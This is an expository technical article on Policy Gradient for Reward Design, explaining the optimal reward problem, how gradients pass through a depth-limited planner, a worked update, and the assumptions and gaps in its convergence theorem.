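# Gradient ascent on the reward parameters of planning agents: the convergence guarantee for a fixed model, and where it fails

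## Two reward functions and an agent that plans

Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a planning agent's reward function while the agent runs, so that the agent does better by its designer's measure. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that choose actions to collect reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis of the University of Michigan introduced PGRD in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) and proved that the adjustments converge if the agent's model of the world stays fixed. Its premise is that the reward an agent pursues need not be the reward its designer cares about.

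### States, observations and average reward

At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a complete description of its current situation. The agent receives an observation that may reveal all or only part of the state, then takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. Chance usually affects which state comes next, so transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is for every state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it can be random, giving each action a probability.

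A reward function assigns a number to what happens at each step. One way to judge a policy over a long run is by its average reward, which is the total reward over N steps divided by N, as N goes to infinity. An agent that earns a reward of 1 on every tenth step and 0 otherwise has an average reward of 0.1. The rewards from early steps don't affect this limit, so an agent that acts badly for a million steps and perfectly ever after scores as well as one that acts perfectly from the start.

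### How the agent plans

The agents that PGRD improves plan afresh at every step instead of storing a policy. They plan with a model T, where T(o′ | o, a) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o′ next if it takes action a after observing o. The agent uses T in place of the true transition probabilities, and T may be wrong. T also predicts the next observation from only the current observation and action, as though the current observation contained everything relevant to the future. This is incorrect when the agent observes only part of the state.

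With the model the agent scores each action by looking d steps ahead. The number d is the planning depth, and the scores come from a recursion:

Q₀(o, a; θ) = R(o, a; θ)

Q_d(o, a; θ) = R(o, a; θ) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b; θ)

Here R is the agent's reward function, and the reward parameters θ are the numbers that determine it. An action's score is its immediate reward plus the best score the agent can get afterward, averaged over the possible outcomes using the model's probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less; Sorg and colleagues set it to 0.95 in their main experiments. The full calculation is a tree that starts at the current observation and branches over actions and outcomes. At d = 0 there is no tree, so the agent ignores the model and compares immediate rewards.

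The agent does not simply take the action with the highest score. It follows a softmax policy, choosing action a with probability

exp(τ Q_d(o, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(τ Q_d(o, b; θ)).

A higher τ makes the choice more deterministic. With τ = 100, the value used in the foraging experiments described below, an action is about 2.7 times as likely as another if its score is 0.01 higher, and about 150 times as likely if its score is 0.05 higher. Under softmax, the probabilities change gradually with the scores, which gradient ascent requires. If the agent always took the top-scoring action, a small change in θ would usually have no effect on its choice and would occasionally switch it to a different action.

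### The optimal reward problem

Reinforcement learning usually uses the same reward function to evaluate the agent and to guide its planning. The optimal reward problem uses a separate function for each. The designer evaluates the agent only by the designer's objective reward, R_O. The agent plans using the agent reward, R(o, a; θ), which the designer can set to any function the parameters θ allow.

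Each choice of θ leads to some behaviour, the behaviour leads to some sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and that sequence brings the designer some amount of objective reward. The long-run average is the objective return:

U(θ) = lim (N→∞) E[ (1/N) Σ_t R_O(s_t) ], for an agent that plans with R(·; θ).

The optimal reward problem is to find θ* = arg max U(θ), the reward parameters that give the designer the highest objective return. The agent reward affects U only through the behaviour it produces, so an agent may collect a great deal of its own reward and still earn a low objective return.

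*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) first posed the problem for evolution, with reproductive fitness as the objective reward and natural selection as the designer. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) recast it for an engineer whose agent has limited capabilities.

In the optimal reward problem, the gap between the two rewards is deliberate. The designer knows the objective reward exactly and could give it to the agent unchanged, but may do better by giving it a different one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes a more familiar problem, in which the designer's preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimizes an approximation to them.

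### Why the two rewards should ever differ

Sorg's doctoral thesis, *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011), which grew out of this work, uses the standard example of a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. Rewarding wins and punishing losses expresses that aim exactly, but those rewards come only at the end of a game. In most positions, a program that looks a few moves ahead will find no win or loss, so every move will score the same. If the designer also rewards capturing the opposing queen, the program has a nearer goal to plan for. The designer doesn't value the capture for its own sake, but the extra reward compensates for the program's limited lookahead. A program that could search every game to its end would not need it.

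Other limits create the same gap. An agent with a wrong model can plan a route to something that is not there, and a different reward may offset the error, for example by penalizing places that the agent models badly. An agent with a partial view may keep returning to a spot it has just found empty, because its current observation does not record the earlier visit.

An agent reward can also do harm. Sorg describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learning to control a simulated bicycle received a small bonus for travelling towards a goal and no penalty for travelling away from it, so the bicycle went round in circles. In the optimal reward problem, that bonus corresponds to a value of θ with a low U(θ), which a search guided by U would have rejected.

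For any agent and environment, the best agent reward is at least as good for the designer as the objective reward, provided that the objective reward is among the choices. As Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) observe in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, this follows from the definition alone, since the maximum over a set cannot be lower than the value of any member. The guarantee applies to θ* but not necessarily to the θ that a particular search returns, and Sorg concedes that designers will in practice have to settle for approximations.

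The other fact is that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a separate reward. If the designer could choose any possible agent, one of them would get the highest achievable objective return using the objective reward itself, so changing the reward could not improve the result. Sorg and his co-authors called this a conjecture in 2010, and Sorg derives it in the thesis from the definition of an unlimited agent. The benefit of a separate agent reward therefore comes entirely from the agent's limitations and shrinks as they do.

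An experiment in the thesis shows how far the best agent reward can stray from the objective reward. The agent learns by trial and error and does not plan. On a six-by-six grid, it can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and use it to catch a fish, worth 1. Fishing takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, long enough to learn fishing but too short to benefit from it, the best reward function Sorg found gave worms a high reward and fish a large penalty. Reversing the designer's ranking in this way increased the objective reward the designer collected.

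### The foraging world

Most of the experiments with PGRD simulate a bird on a grid of three rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows into corridors, and the bird can cross between them only in the left column. A worm sits at the right end of one corridor. At each step the bird can move in one of the four compass directions or eat, and eating works only on the worm's square. After the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at the right end of one of the other two corridors, chosen at random. With probability 0.1 a move fails and the bird goes in a random direction instead. A move into a wall leaves it where it is. The objective reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 otherwise, so the objective return is the average number of worms eaten per step. If no move ever failed, a bird acting optimally would need five or six moves and one eat action for each worm, which works out to about 0.16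 worms per step.

The worm is never more than six moves away, so a bird with a correct model and planning depth d = 6 can find the worm in its planning tree from any square. A bird with d = 3 and the objective reward often cannot, because when the worm lies in another corridor, every branch of the tree may end before the meal. Every action then scores zero, softmax gives all actions the same probability, and the bird wanders until it comes within range of the worm.

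Sorg and colleagues measured how much a better reward function improved performance at different planning depths, using an earlier version of this world where moves never failed and the reward for eating arrived one step later. They searched for a good reward function separately at each depth, then ran each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged over 200 trials. At d = 7 and above, the agent could always plan far enough ahead to reach the delayed reward, and no other reward function could improve on the objective reward. At the opposite extreme, the agent ignored reward and acted at random, so a better reward function made no difference either. At depths in between, the gain was large, and at some of them a better reward function helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

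They also tried a bird that could see the worm only when standing on it. This bird planned without any depth limit, but with a model that took the current observation for the whole truth. Its results, in worms per step, were these:

| Agent | Average objective reward |
|---|---|
| Planning with the objective reward | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Planning with the best reward found | 0.0745 |
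| Planning while keeping track of where the worm might be | 0.1153 |

Unlimited planning on a bad model did far worse than no planning, because the bird kept checking the same place. Changing the reward, while leaving the model's false assumption in place, let the agent achieve roughly two thirds of what the best-informed agent did. This is encouraging evidence for using reward to make up for a poor model, though the search adjusted only two numbers in a world of nine squares.

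### The table reward and the recency reward

For the gradient experiments, Sorg and colleagues gave the bird two families of agent reward. The table reward has a separate parameter for every combination of observation and action, 324 in Sorg's account. It can directly compensate for the bird's short-sightedness. One entry might give 0.2 for moving left when the bird is at the end of the top corridor and the worm is in the bottom one, and other entries could reward the moves along the rest of the route. But nothing learned about one entry carries over to another, and the number of entries grows with the number of observations. Sorg and colleagues note that such a table would not be feasible in a large problem.

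The recency reward is much more compact. It is a weighted sum of four features, and the weights are the reward parameters θ:

- the objective reward;
- a constant;
- a bonus for places the bird has not visited lately, equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the last visit;
- a similar bonus for actions the bird has not lately taken in that place.

Before weighting, the place bonus is 0.5 for a square last visited two steps ago and 0.95 for one last visited twenty steps ago. A positive weight on this bonus makes the bird search the corridors fairly systematically, which helps when the worm is out of sight or beyond the planning depth. Sorg expected the bonus for neglected actions to be redundant and included it partly to see whether PGRD would learn to ignore it.

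Since the bonuses depend on where the bird has been, the agent needs a small memory, which Sorg and colleagues call its internal state. The bonuses therefore change from step to step even when θ does not. But during planning the agent keeps this memory fixed, so an imagined visit to a square does not use up the bonus for going there.

Before gradient methods, researchers chose among reward functions by trying them. Singh and colleagues ran simulated lifetimes for each of 3,240 candidates in their 2009 study and 54,000 in the 2010 study, while other groups used genetic algorithms, which create new candidates from the more successful old ones. Exhaustive search is infeasible for the table reward, because even if each of the 324 entries could take only three values, there would be about 10¹⁵⁴ tables to try. PGRD instead starts from a single θ and uses the agent's experience to estimate which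 small change would raise U(θ).

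## How the gradient passes through the planner

The gradient of the objective return, ∇U(θ), has one component for each reward parameter, which is the rate at which U changes as that parameter increases and the others stay the same. Gradient ascent moves θ a small distance in the direction of the gradient, estimates the gradient again at the new θ, and repeats. PGRD has to estimate the gradient because U depends on how the world responds to the agent, and PGRD has no formula for that response.

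### Reward parameters as policy parameters

A planner turns a reward function into behaviour. If the model, the planning depth, γ and τ are fixed, each value of θ determines the probability of every action in every situation. The reward parameters are therefore also the parameters of a policy, μ(a | o; θ). Sorg and colleagues built PGRD on this idea because it lets them use policy-gradient methods, a long-established family of algorithms that improve a policy by adjusting its parameters.

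Control engineers treat planners the same way. In model-predictive control, a controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, and plans again. *Fine-Tuning of Neural Network Approximate MPC without Retraining via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes such a planner as an implicit policy and notes that common solvers can compute how the planned action changes with the parameters. In *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025), the planner is the policy of a reinforcement learning agent, even though its model usually only approximates the real system. The parameters in this work can include parts of the model and the constraints as well as the costs, whereas PGRD adjusts only the reward.

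Since θ affects U only through the agent's behaviour, the chain rule of calculus splits ∇U(θ) into two factors:

- how the objective return changes with the action probabilities;
- how the action probabilities change with θ.

The first factor depends on the world, so the agent has to estimate it from experience. The second depends only on the planner, and the agent can compute it without taking any action.

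### Estimating the first factor from experience

Suppose that the agent makes a single choice and that action a brings objective reward r(a). The expected reward is Σ_a μ(a; θ) r(a), and its gradient is Σ_a ∇μ(a; θ) r(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(a; θ) gives

Σ_a μ(a; θ) · r(a) · ∇μ(a; θ)/μ(a; θ).

This is an average over the actions the agent takes when it follows its own policy. The agent can therefore act as usual, multiply each reward by ∇μ/μ for the action it took, and average the results. The ratio ∇μ/μ equals ∇ log μ, the gradient of the action's log-probability, so a step along it makes that action more likely.

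In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), Baxter and Bartlett extended this method to an agent that acts indefinitely and may see only part of the state. Their estimate of the gradient is the long-run average of

∇ log μ(a_t | o_t; θ) · (r_{t+1} + β r_{t+2} + β² r_{t+3} + …),

where r is the objective reward. Each action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, and the trace decay β reduces the credit for later ones. If a bird's move leads to a worm that it eats six steps later, the move gets 53% of the credit at β = 0.9, 0.4% at β = 0.4 and none at β = 0.

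The estimate approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1, but it also gets noisier. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver, in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), give the variance as proportional to 1/(1 − β)² and the bias as proportional to 1 − β. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the bias to a tenth and multiplies the variance by a hundred. The bias also grows with how long the starting state keeps influencing later states. Some bias is tolerable, since a small enough step improves the return whenever the estimated direction is within 90 degrees of the true one. In a test world with three states, Baxter and colleagues found that even β = 0 gave a direction indistinguishable from the true one. β must be higher when reward arrives many steps after the action that earned it.

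### Computing the second factor through the planner

The planner's recursion for the score Q_d is simple to differentiate with respect to θ, except for the maximum over the actions b available at the next observation o′. If one action b* has the highest score at o′, a small enough change in θ leaves it on top, so the maximum changes at the same rate as the score of b*. This gives a second recursion:

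∇Q₀(o, a; θ) = ∇R(o, a; θ)

∇Q_d(o, a; θ) = ∇R(o, a; θ) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) · ∇Q_{d−1}(o′, b*; θ),

where b* is the best action at o′ when d − 1 steps of planning remain. It has the same form as the planning recursion, with ∇R in place of R and with the best actions already known. The agent can therefore compute scores and gradients together in one pass through the tree.

Sorg and colleagues adapted this result from Neu and Szepesvári. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2007) describes how to make a program imitate an expert by adjusting a reward function until planning with it reproduces the expert's choices. PGRD has no expert to imitate and uses the same derivative to raise the objective return.

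When the reward is a weighted sum of features, as the recency reward is, the slope of R with respect to a weight is the value of the corresponding feature. The slope of Q_d with respect to that weight is the discounted total of the feature that the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its best plan. For example, the score of a plan that passes through many neglected squares is sensitive to the weight on the bonus for visiting them.

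The reward does not have to be linear. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016), Guo, Singh and colleagues passed the gradient through a planner that samples possible futures and into a neural network that supplies part of the reward.

Neu and Szepesvári proved their version for planning without a depth limit, where the score is the limit approached as plans get deeper. They first bounded how fast the score can change with θ. If a change in θ alters every immediate reward by at most ε, it alters the score by at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), or 20ε when γ = 0.95. By Rademacher's theorem, a function with bounded steepness has a gradient almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of θ with zero volume. They then showed that repeatedly applying the gradient recursion converges to that gradient.

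The remaining step is from scores to probabilities. For a softmax policy,

∇μ(a | o; θ) = τ · μ(a | o; θ) · [∇Q_d(o, a; θ) − Σ_b μ(b | o; θ) ∇Q_d(o, b; θ)].

An action becomes more likely when its score rises faster than the scores do on average, with each action weighted by how often the agent takes it. Dividing the gradient of μ(a | o; θ) by μ(a | o; θ) gives ∇ log μ, which is required for the estimate of ∇U.

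The formula comes from Sorg's thesis. The 2010 conference paper omits the weights μ(b | o; θ) from the sum. This must be a slip, because the action probabilities add up to one, so their gradients must add up to zero, and without the weights they generally do not. Neu and Szepesvári's formula also includes the weights.

### Ties between actions

The gradient recursion assumes that a single action attains each maximum. Suppose the agent can choose between two actions at some future observation, with scores θ₁ and θ₂. The value of being there is max(θ₁, θ₂), which rises one for one with θ₁ when θ₁ > θ₂ and is constant in θ₁ when θ₁ < θ₂. At θ₁ = θ₂, raising θ₁ increases the value but lowering it has no effect, so the value has no derivative with respect to θ₁ at that point.

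A subgradient replaces the gradient at such a point. For a function like this one, whose kinks all bend upward, a subgradient is the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph at the kink and never rises above it. At the tie, (1, 0), (0, 1) and any weighted average of the two are subgradients of max(θ₁, θ₂). If the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily and continues the recursion, it gets a subgradient of the score, by Neu and Szepesvári's result.

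Ties between actions cause kinks only inside the planning tree, because the agent chooses its current action by softmax, which is smooth. Ties inside the tree are rare if θ is random but common if the agent starts with a table reward equal to the objective reward, as in some of the foraging experiments. Nearly all the entries are then zero, so many plans have exactly the same score.

One way to remove the kinks is to replace the planner's maximum with a smooth approximation. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) uses approximations such as (1/k) log Σ_b exp(k Q_b), which gets closer to the true maximum as k increases. For two tied actions, the error is (log 2)/k, or about 0.007 at k = 100. The gradient averages over all future actions, with most of the weight on the best ones. But an agent that plans with the true maximum follows a slightly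 different policy, so the smoothed gradient is exact only if the agent also plans with the smoothed maximum.

### The algorithm step by step

PGRD keeps two lists of numbers, each with one entry per reward parameter. One is θ itself. The other is the trace z, which starts at zero and records how the agent's recent choices depended on θ. At every time step t the agent does the following:

1. It plans from the current observation with the model T and the current reward, computing the score Q_d and its gradient for each action.
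2. It picks an action a_t at random with the softmax probabilities.
3. It takes the action and receives the objective reward r_{t+1} and the next observation.
4. It updates the trace: z_{t+1} = β z_t + ∇ log μ(a_t | o_t; θ_t).
5. It updates the reward parameters: θ_{t+1} = θ_t + α_t (r_{t+1} z_{t+1} − λ θ_t).
6. It updates its internal state, such as the record of when it last visited each square.

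The step size α_t sets how far θ moves. The term λθ_t pulls the parameters towards zero so that they cannot grow without limit, which matters for the convergence proof. In their experiments, Sorg and colleagues set λ to 0 and kept each parameter between −1 and 1.

The trace lets the agent distribute credit without storing its history. When a reward arrives, z contains the gradient for every earlier choice, discounted by β for each step since. If λ = 0, θ changes only on steps that bring objective reward. In the foraging world, this happens when the bird eats a worm, and each meal makes the choices that led to it more likely.

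Steps 4 and 5 come from OLPOMDP, a policy-gradient algorithm Bartlett and Baxter introduced in 2000 in *Stochastic Optimisation of Controlled Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. It learns from a single continuous run of experience and needs no knowledge of the underlying state. Sorg and colleagues chose OLPOMDP for its simplicity and added the planning, the gradient through the planner and a more general internal state. Sorg notes that other policy-gradient methods would work in principle.

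At d = 0, where the agent only compares immediate rewards, the gradient of the score is ∇R and PGRD becomes OLPOMDP with a softmax policy. The reward function is then just a table or formula of action scores. The recency reward works poorly at d = 0 because its bonus for neglected places depends on where the bird is now, so it adds the same amount to every action's score and doesn't affect the choice. With d > 0, the bonus can favour a move towards a neglected square.

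Planning is the main computation in a PGRD step. If each action has several possible outcomes, the tree grows exponentially with depth. With five actions and four outcomes for each, it has 20 branches per step and 64 million paths at d = 6. When there are few possible observations, it takes less computation to score all of them at depth 0, then at depth 1, and so on. With 100 observations, each extra step of depth needs about 2,000 terms, for a total of about 12,000 at d = 6.

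To compute the gradient, the planner stores a list of slopes, one for each reward parameter, alongside the score at each point of the calculation. Time and memory therefore grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which is manageable even for a table with thousands of entries.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose that an agent has two actions. According to its model, A leads to place X with probability 0.8 and to place Y with probability 0.2, while B always leads to Y. The agent reward is θ₁ at X, θ₂ at Y and zero at the start. Let θ = (1, 0), γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and d = 1. The scores are

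Q(A) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72

Q(B) = 0.9 × 0 = 0.

Softmax gives A a probability of e^0.72/(e^0.72 + 1), about 0.673, and B the remaining 0.327. The gradients of the scores are the discounted chances of reaching each place:

∇Q(A) = (0.9 × 0.8, 0.9 × 0.2) = (0.72, 0.18)

∇Q(B) = (0, 0.9).

The weighted average of the two is about (0.484, 0.416). If the agent takes A, the gradient of log μ(A) is ∇Q(A) minus this average, or about (0.236, −0.236). Suppose the objective reward is 1, the step size is 0.1, λ is 0 and the trace starts empty. Then θ moves to about (1.024, −0.024). When the agent plans again from the same start, it chooses A with probability 0.680 instead of 0.673.

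A single update does not show that A is the better action. If B also earned an objective reward of 1, taking B would move θ the other way, by 0.1 × (−0.484, 0.484). That step is about twice as large, but the agent takes B about half as often, so the two cancel on average. Over many trials, θ drifts towards A only if A brings more objective reward than B. The estimate is noisy because individual updates can be much larger than this drift.

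### A wrong model still gives the right gradient

The calculation above used the model's probability of 0.8 for reaching X. If the true probability were 0.3, the gradient of log μ(A) would still be (0.236, −0.236), because it measures how the agent's choice responds to θ, and the agent uses 0.8 to make that choice. Raising θ₁ by 0.01 raises the agent's probability of choosing A by about 0.0016, whatever the true probability of reaching X is.

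Baxter and Bartlett's analysis shows why this holds in general. The probability of any history of states, observations and actions is the product of the true transition probabilities, the observation probabilities, and the policy's probability μ for each action taken. The transition and observation probabilities do not depend on θ, so they drop out when one differentiates the logarithm of the product. Only the terms ∇ log μ remain, and the agent can compute them from its own decision rule. Baxter and Bartlett explicitly include policies that choose actions by looking ahead.

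In PGRD, the model T is part of the agent's decision rule, like τ or the planning depth. The update uses the observations and objective rewards that the agent actually receives. These already reflect the true consequences of its actions, so the estimate of ∇U needs no correction for errors in T. The estimate's only systematic error is the bias from setting β below 1, which would be present even with a perfect model.

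Correcting the model in the gradient but not in the planner would do harm. Suppose that the agent plans as before, but that in the real world A always leads to Y and B always leads to X, and that the designer gets a reward of 1 for reaching X. The agent takes B and earns the reward. Using its own wrong model, it computes ∇ log μ(B) = (−0.484, 0.484), and θ moves to about (0.952, 0.048). This update is in the right direction even though it lowers the agent's reward for X. The agent believes that B leads to Y, so a higher reward for Y raises its probability of choosing B, from 0.327 to 0.343.

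If the gradient recursion used the true transition probabilities, the same experience would give (0.605, −0.605) and move θ to about (1.061, −0.061). The agent would still plan with the wrong model, so the higher reward for X would make it choose A more often, and the probability of reaching X would fall to 0.308.

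## What the convergence theorem proves

Even with a wrong model, PGRD estimates the gradient of U correctly apart from the bias due to β. It does not follow that a long series of noisy steps will take θ anywhere in particular. Theorem 2 of Sorg and colleagues supplies the missing step. It applies if β is at least 0 and below 1, λ is above 0, and the step sizes satisfy

Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞.

Then, with probability one, the reward parameters converge to the set of stable equilibrium points of the differential equation

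dθ/dt = ∇_β U(θ) − λθ.

Here ∇_β U(θ) is the approximate gradient, the long-run average of r_t z_t (objective reward times trace) for an agent that keeps θ fixed. An equilibrium point is a value of θ at which the right-hand side is zero, so θ has no tendency to move. It is stable if θ returns to it after any small displacement.

### From noisy steps to a smooth path

A single PGRD update contains very little information, and on most steps, when the bird eats nothing, only the penalty changes θ. Baxter and Bartlett also point out that when θ is updated at every step, the expected update at a given step need not point along the gradient. Only the sum of the updates over many steps does, so the usual convergence proofs for noisy gradient methods don't apply directly.

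The differential equation avoids this problem because the step sizes are small. If α_t is small enough, θ barely changes while the bird eats hundreds of worms, and the average update over that time is close to ∇_β U(θ) − λθ. The total change in θ is then close to this average multiplied by the sum of the step sizes. A solution of the differential equation changes by the same amount if time in the equation advances by α_t at step t. As the step sizes shrink, θ follows the solutions more closely and ends up where they do.

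The first step-size condition, that the step sizes sum to infinity, prevents θ from stopping early just because the steps shrink too fast. With α_t = 1/t², the steps add up to only about 1.64, so θ could stop far from any equilibrium. The second condition, that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, makes the noise die out. Each update adds a random error with variance proportional to α_t², so the total variance of the errors still to come shrinks to zero. A constant step size fails this condition, and θ keeps fluctuating around the equilibrium. The sequence α_t = 1/t meets both conditions.

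The argument also needs θ to stay within bounds, which is the job of the penalty. The update in step 5 of the algorithm is the same as

θ_{t+1} = (1 − α_t λ) θ_t + α_t λ · (r_{t+1} z_{t+1} / λ).

When α_t λ is at most 1, the new θ is a weighted average of the old θ and the vector r_{t+1} z_{t+1}/λ. If the length of ∇ log μ never exceeds B, the length of the trace never exceeds B/(1 − β). Since the objective reward lies between 0 and 1, a θ that starts within a distance B/(λ(1 − β)) of zero then stays within that distance. Without the penalty there may be no such limit. A softmax agent that has found the right actions can usually keep improving slightly by repeatedly doubling all its rewards, which makes its choices more deterministic.

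### The premises and what breaks without them

The theorem requires a finite number of situations, counting the agent's memory as part of the situation. With the recency reward, the grid alone does not determine the probabilities of what happens next, but the grid and the bird's memory together do. For environment state s and internal state i, the probability of moving to s′ and i′ is

M(s, i → s′, i′) = Σ_{o,a} μ(a | i; θ) · P(s′ | s, a) · Ω(o | s′) · ψ(i′ | i, a, o).

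P gives the true transition probabilities, Ω gives the probability of each observation, and ψ is the rule for updating the memory. The construction depends on θ only through μ. It lets Sorg and colleagues handle history-dependent rewards and partially observed environments in the same way.

The theorem assumes a finite number of combined states. If the number is infinite, the agent can keep entering new ones forever, and the long-run averages in the theorem may not exist. The recency reward breaks this assumption because its counts of steps since the last visit have no upper limit. This seems harmless, since capping every count at 1,000 would make the memory finite and change no bonus by more than 0.001. Infinite environments are a more serious problem. Bartlett and Baxter note that OLPOMDP can run in them, but a year later Baxter and Bartlett still listed convergence results for infinite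 state spaces as future work.

The combined chain must also have a unique stationary distribution for every θ. This distribution gives the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Because it is unique, U(θ) does not depend on where the agent starts, and a single long run is enough to estimate it. If a world instead has two rooms that the agent can enter but never leave, a single run shows only what θ earns in one of them, and U(θ) has no single value. Baxter and Bartlett describe the assumption as mostly a convenience for estimating one gradient, since any finite chain eventually settles into a set of states it never leaves. They add that it is more restrictive under gradient ascent, because it requires this set to stay the same as the parameters change.

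The theorem is useless in some worlds that satisfy its premise. For example, a robot might be able to fall into a pit and never get out. Softmax gives every action a positive probability, so if the pit is always within reach, the robot eventually falls in, whatever its reward function, and spends all but a finite part of its time there. The stationary distribution is unique, but U(θ) is the same for every θ, so the gradient is zero everywhere. PGRD converges only because the penalty shrinks θ to zero.

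The next premise is that the gradient of the agent reward with respect to θ is bounded in length. For a weighted sum of features, the features must be bounded. The recency bonus meets this condition because it stays below 1, whereas a raw count of steps since the last visit would not. If the gradient were unbounded, a single update could change θ by an arbitrarily large amount. The bound can still be large. If the reward gradient has a length of at most 1, then with γ = 0.95 and d = 6 the gradient of a score has a length of at most about 6, and with τ = 100 the gradient of log μ can be as long as 1,200. The theorem holds in that case, though learning may be very noisy.

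Sorg and colleagues also assume that PGRD never reaches a θ at which the action probabilities have a kink. They argue that kinks occupy zero volume, and that the assumption may be stronger than necessary because related algorithms converge using subgradients. The first argument does not rule out starting on a kink, and an agent that starts with the objective reward as its table reward does so. The second is not enough either, because using subgradients for the scores need not produce a subgradient of anything. A planner's score has only kinks that bend upward, but the softmax formula subtracts the scores of other actions, so the kinks in the action probabilities can bend either way. If U has a peak shaped like the ridge of a tent, no point at the top has zero gradient, so the theorem's description of the limit does not fit.

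Finally, the model and the planning depth must stay fixed so that each θ corresponds to one policy. Otherwise, U(θ) and the differential equation are not well defined. An agent that learns its model while PGRD runs can behave differently later with the same θ.

### What the paper proves and what it inherits

Sorg and colleagues omit the proof of Theorem 2, which they call a straightforward extension of Theorem 6 in the paper that introduced OLPOMDP. That earlier theorem, by Bartlett and Baxter, proves that OLPOMDP converges with probability one for a policy with adjustable parameters. Its condition on the stationary distribution is similar but covers only the states of the environment. OLPOMDP works however the agent computes its action probabilities, as long as they vary smoothly enough with the parameters. PGRD uses a planner to compute them, which requires two additions, the gradient through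 the planner and an enlarged chain that includes the agent's memory.

The extension may be harder than it sounds. Proofs of this kind usually require the gradient to change at a limited rate as the parameters change. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) states this condition for a related result, requiring that the gradients at two points differ by at most a constant multiple of the distance between the points. A planner with d > 0 can violate this condition even if θ never lands exactly on a kink, because the gradient jumps when θ steps across one. This problem does not arise at d = 0, where the calculation contains no maximum. A proof for deeper planners can probably be built on the theory of differential equations with jumps, but the published argument does not do this.

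Later authors have sometimes credited the original theorem with more than PGRD's version states. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write that OLPOMDP was proven to converge to a local maximum of the average reward. But with a fixed β below 1, the approximate gradient is generally not zero at such a maximum, so one can expect convergence to a nearby point at most. Sorg and colleagues say more carefully that the equilibrium "will typically correspond to some local optimum" of U.

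### Where θ comes to rest

Changing θ affects the objective return in two ways. It changes how much discounted reward the agent goes on to collect from each state, and it changes how often the agent is in each state. Baxter and Bartlett split the true gradient accordingly. Let π(s) be the share of time spent in state s and J_β(s) the expected objective reward from s onward, discounted by β at each step. Then

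∇U = (1 − β) Σ_s π(s) ∇J_β(s) + (1 − β) Σ_s J_β(s) ∇π(s).

PGRD's approximate gradient points in the direction of the first sum, and the second sum is the bias. The factor 1 − β makes the bias small as β approaches 1, even though J_β grows in proportion to 1/(1 − β), because the growing part of J_β is the same for every state and cancels. It cancels because the shares π(s) always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero.

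The remaining bias depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the agent takes to forget where it started. For chains that satisfy a technical condition, Baxter and Bartlett bound the relative error along the true gradient by a quantity proportional to

(1 − β) / (1 − βρ),

where ρ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the influence of the starting state shrinks at each step. If ρ = 0.9, that influence falls to a tenth in 22 steps, and the expression is 0.53 for β = 0.9 and 0.09 for β = 0.99. If ρ = 0.99, the same decline takes about 230 steps, and even β = 0.99 gives 0.50. The designer usually does not know ρ, and it can change as θ changes the agent's behaviour.

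The full bound also divides by the length of the true gradient. Far from a peak, the true gradient may be long enough that a modest bias still leaves the step pointing uphill. Near a peak, the true gradient shrinks to zero but the bias generally does not, so the bias helps determine where θ stops.

The penalty also shifts the stopping point. Suppose there is one parameter, β introduces no bias, and near its peak U has slope k(m − θ), where m is the peak's location and k is its curvature. The differential equation comes to rest where k(m − θ) = λθ, so θ = km/(k + λ). With m = 0.2, k = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, θ stops at 0.18, quite close to the peak. If the peak is much flatter, with k = 0.001, θ stops at 0.018. The penalty therefore moves θ furthest in directions where U is flat, which is where the designer loses least per unit of movement. But it pulls θ towards zero reward rather than the objective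 reward, and an agent whose rewards are all zero acts at random.

A smaller λ reduces the shift but lets θ move further before the penalty stops it. The theorem holds for any positive λ but gives no basis for choosing its value.

The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes. With α_t = 1/t, a million steps cover about 14 units of time in the differential equation, and a trillion steps cover about 28. If θ starts on a nearly flat stretch of U, it may barely move in that time.

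### A direction that is not a gradient

PGRD leaves out part of the gradient of U, and it may not follow the exact gradient of any other function either. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, showed that a closely related update for tasks divided into episodes need not be the gradient of any function. That update discounts the rewards that follow each action but gives early and late actions in an episode the same weight. All eight of the popular policy-gradient algorithms they reviewed also weight early and late actions equally, though most differ from this simple update in other ways.

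Their theorem does not directly cover PGRD, which runs without episodes and aims to maximize average reward. But the cause is present in both settings. In their analysis, as in Baxter and Bartlett's, the update is a weighted sum of the gradients of discounted values, and it leaves out the derivatives of the weights, even though the weights also depend on θ.

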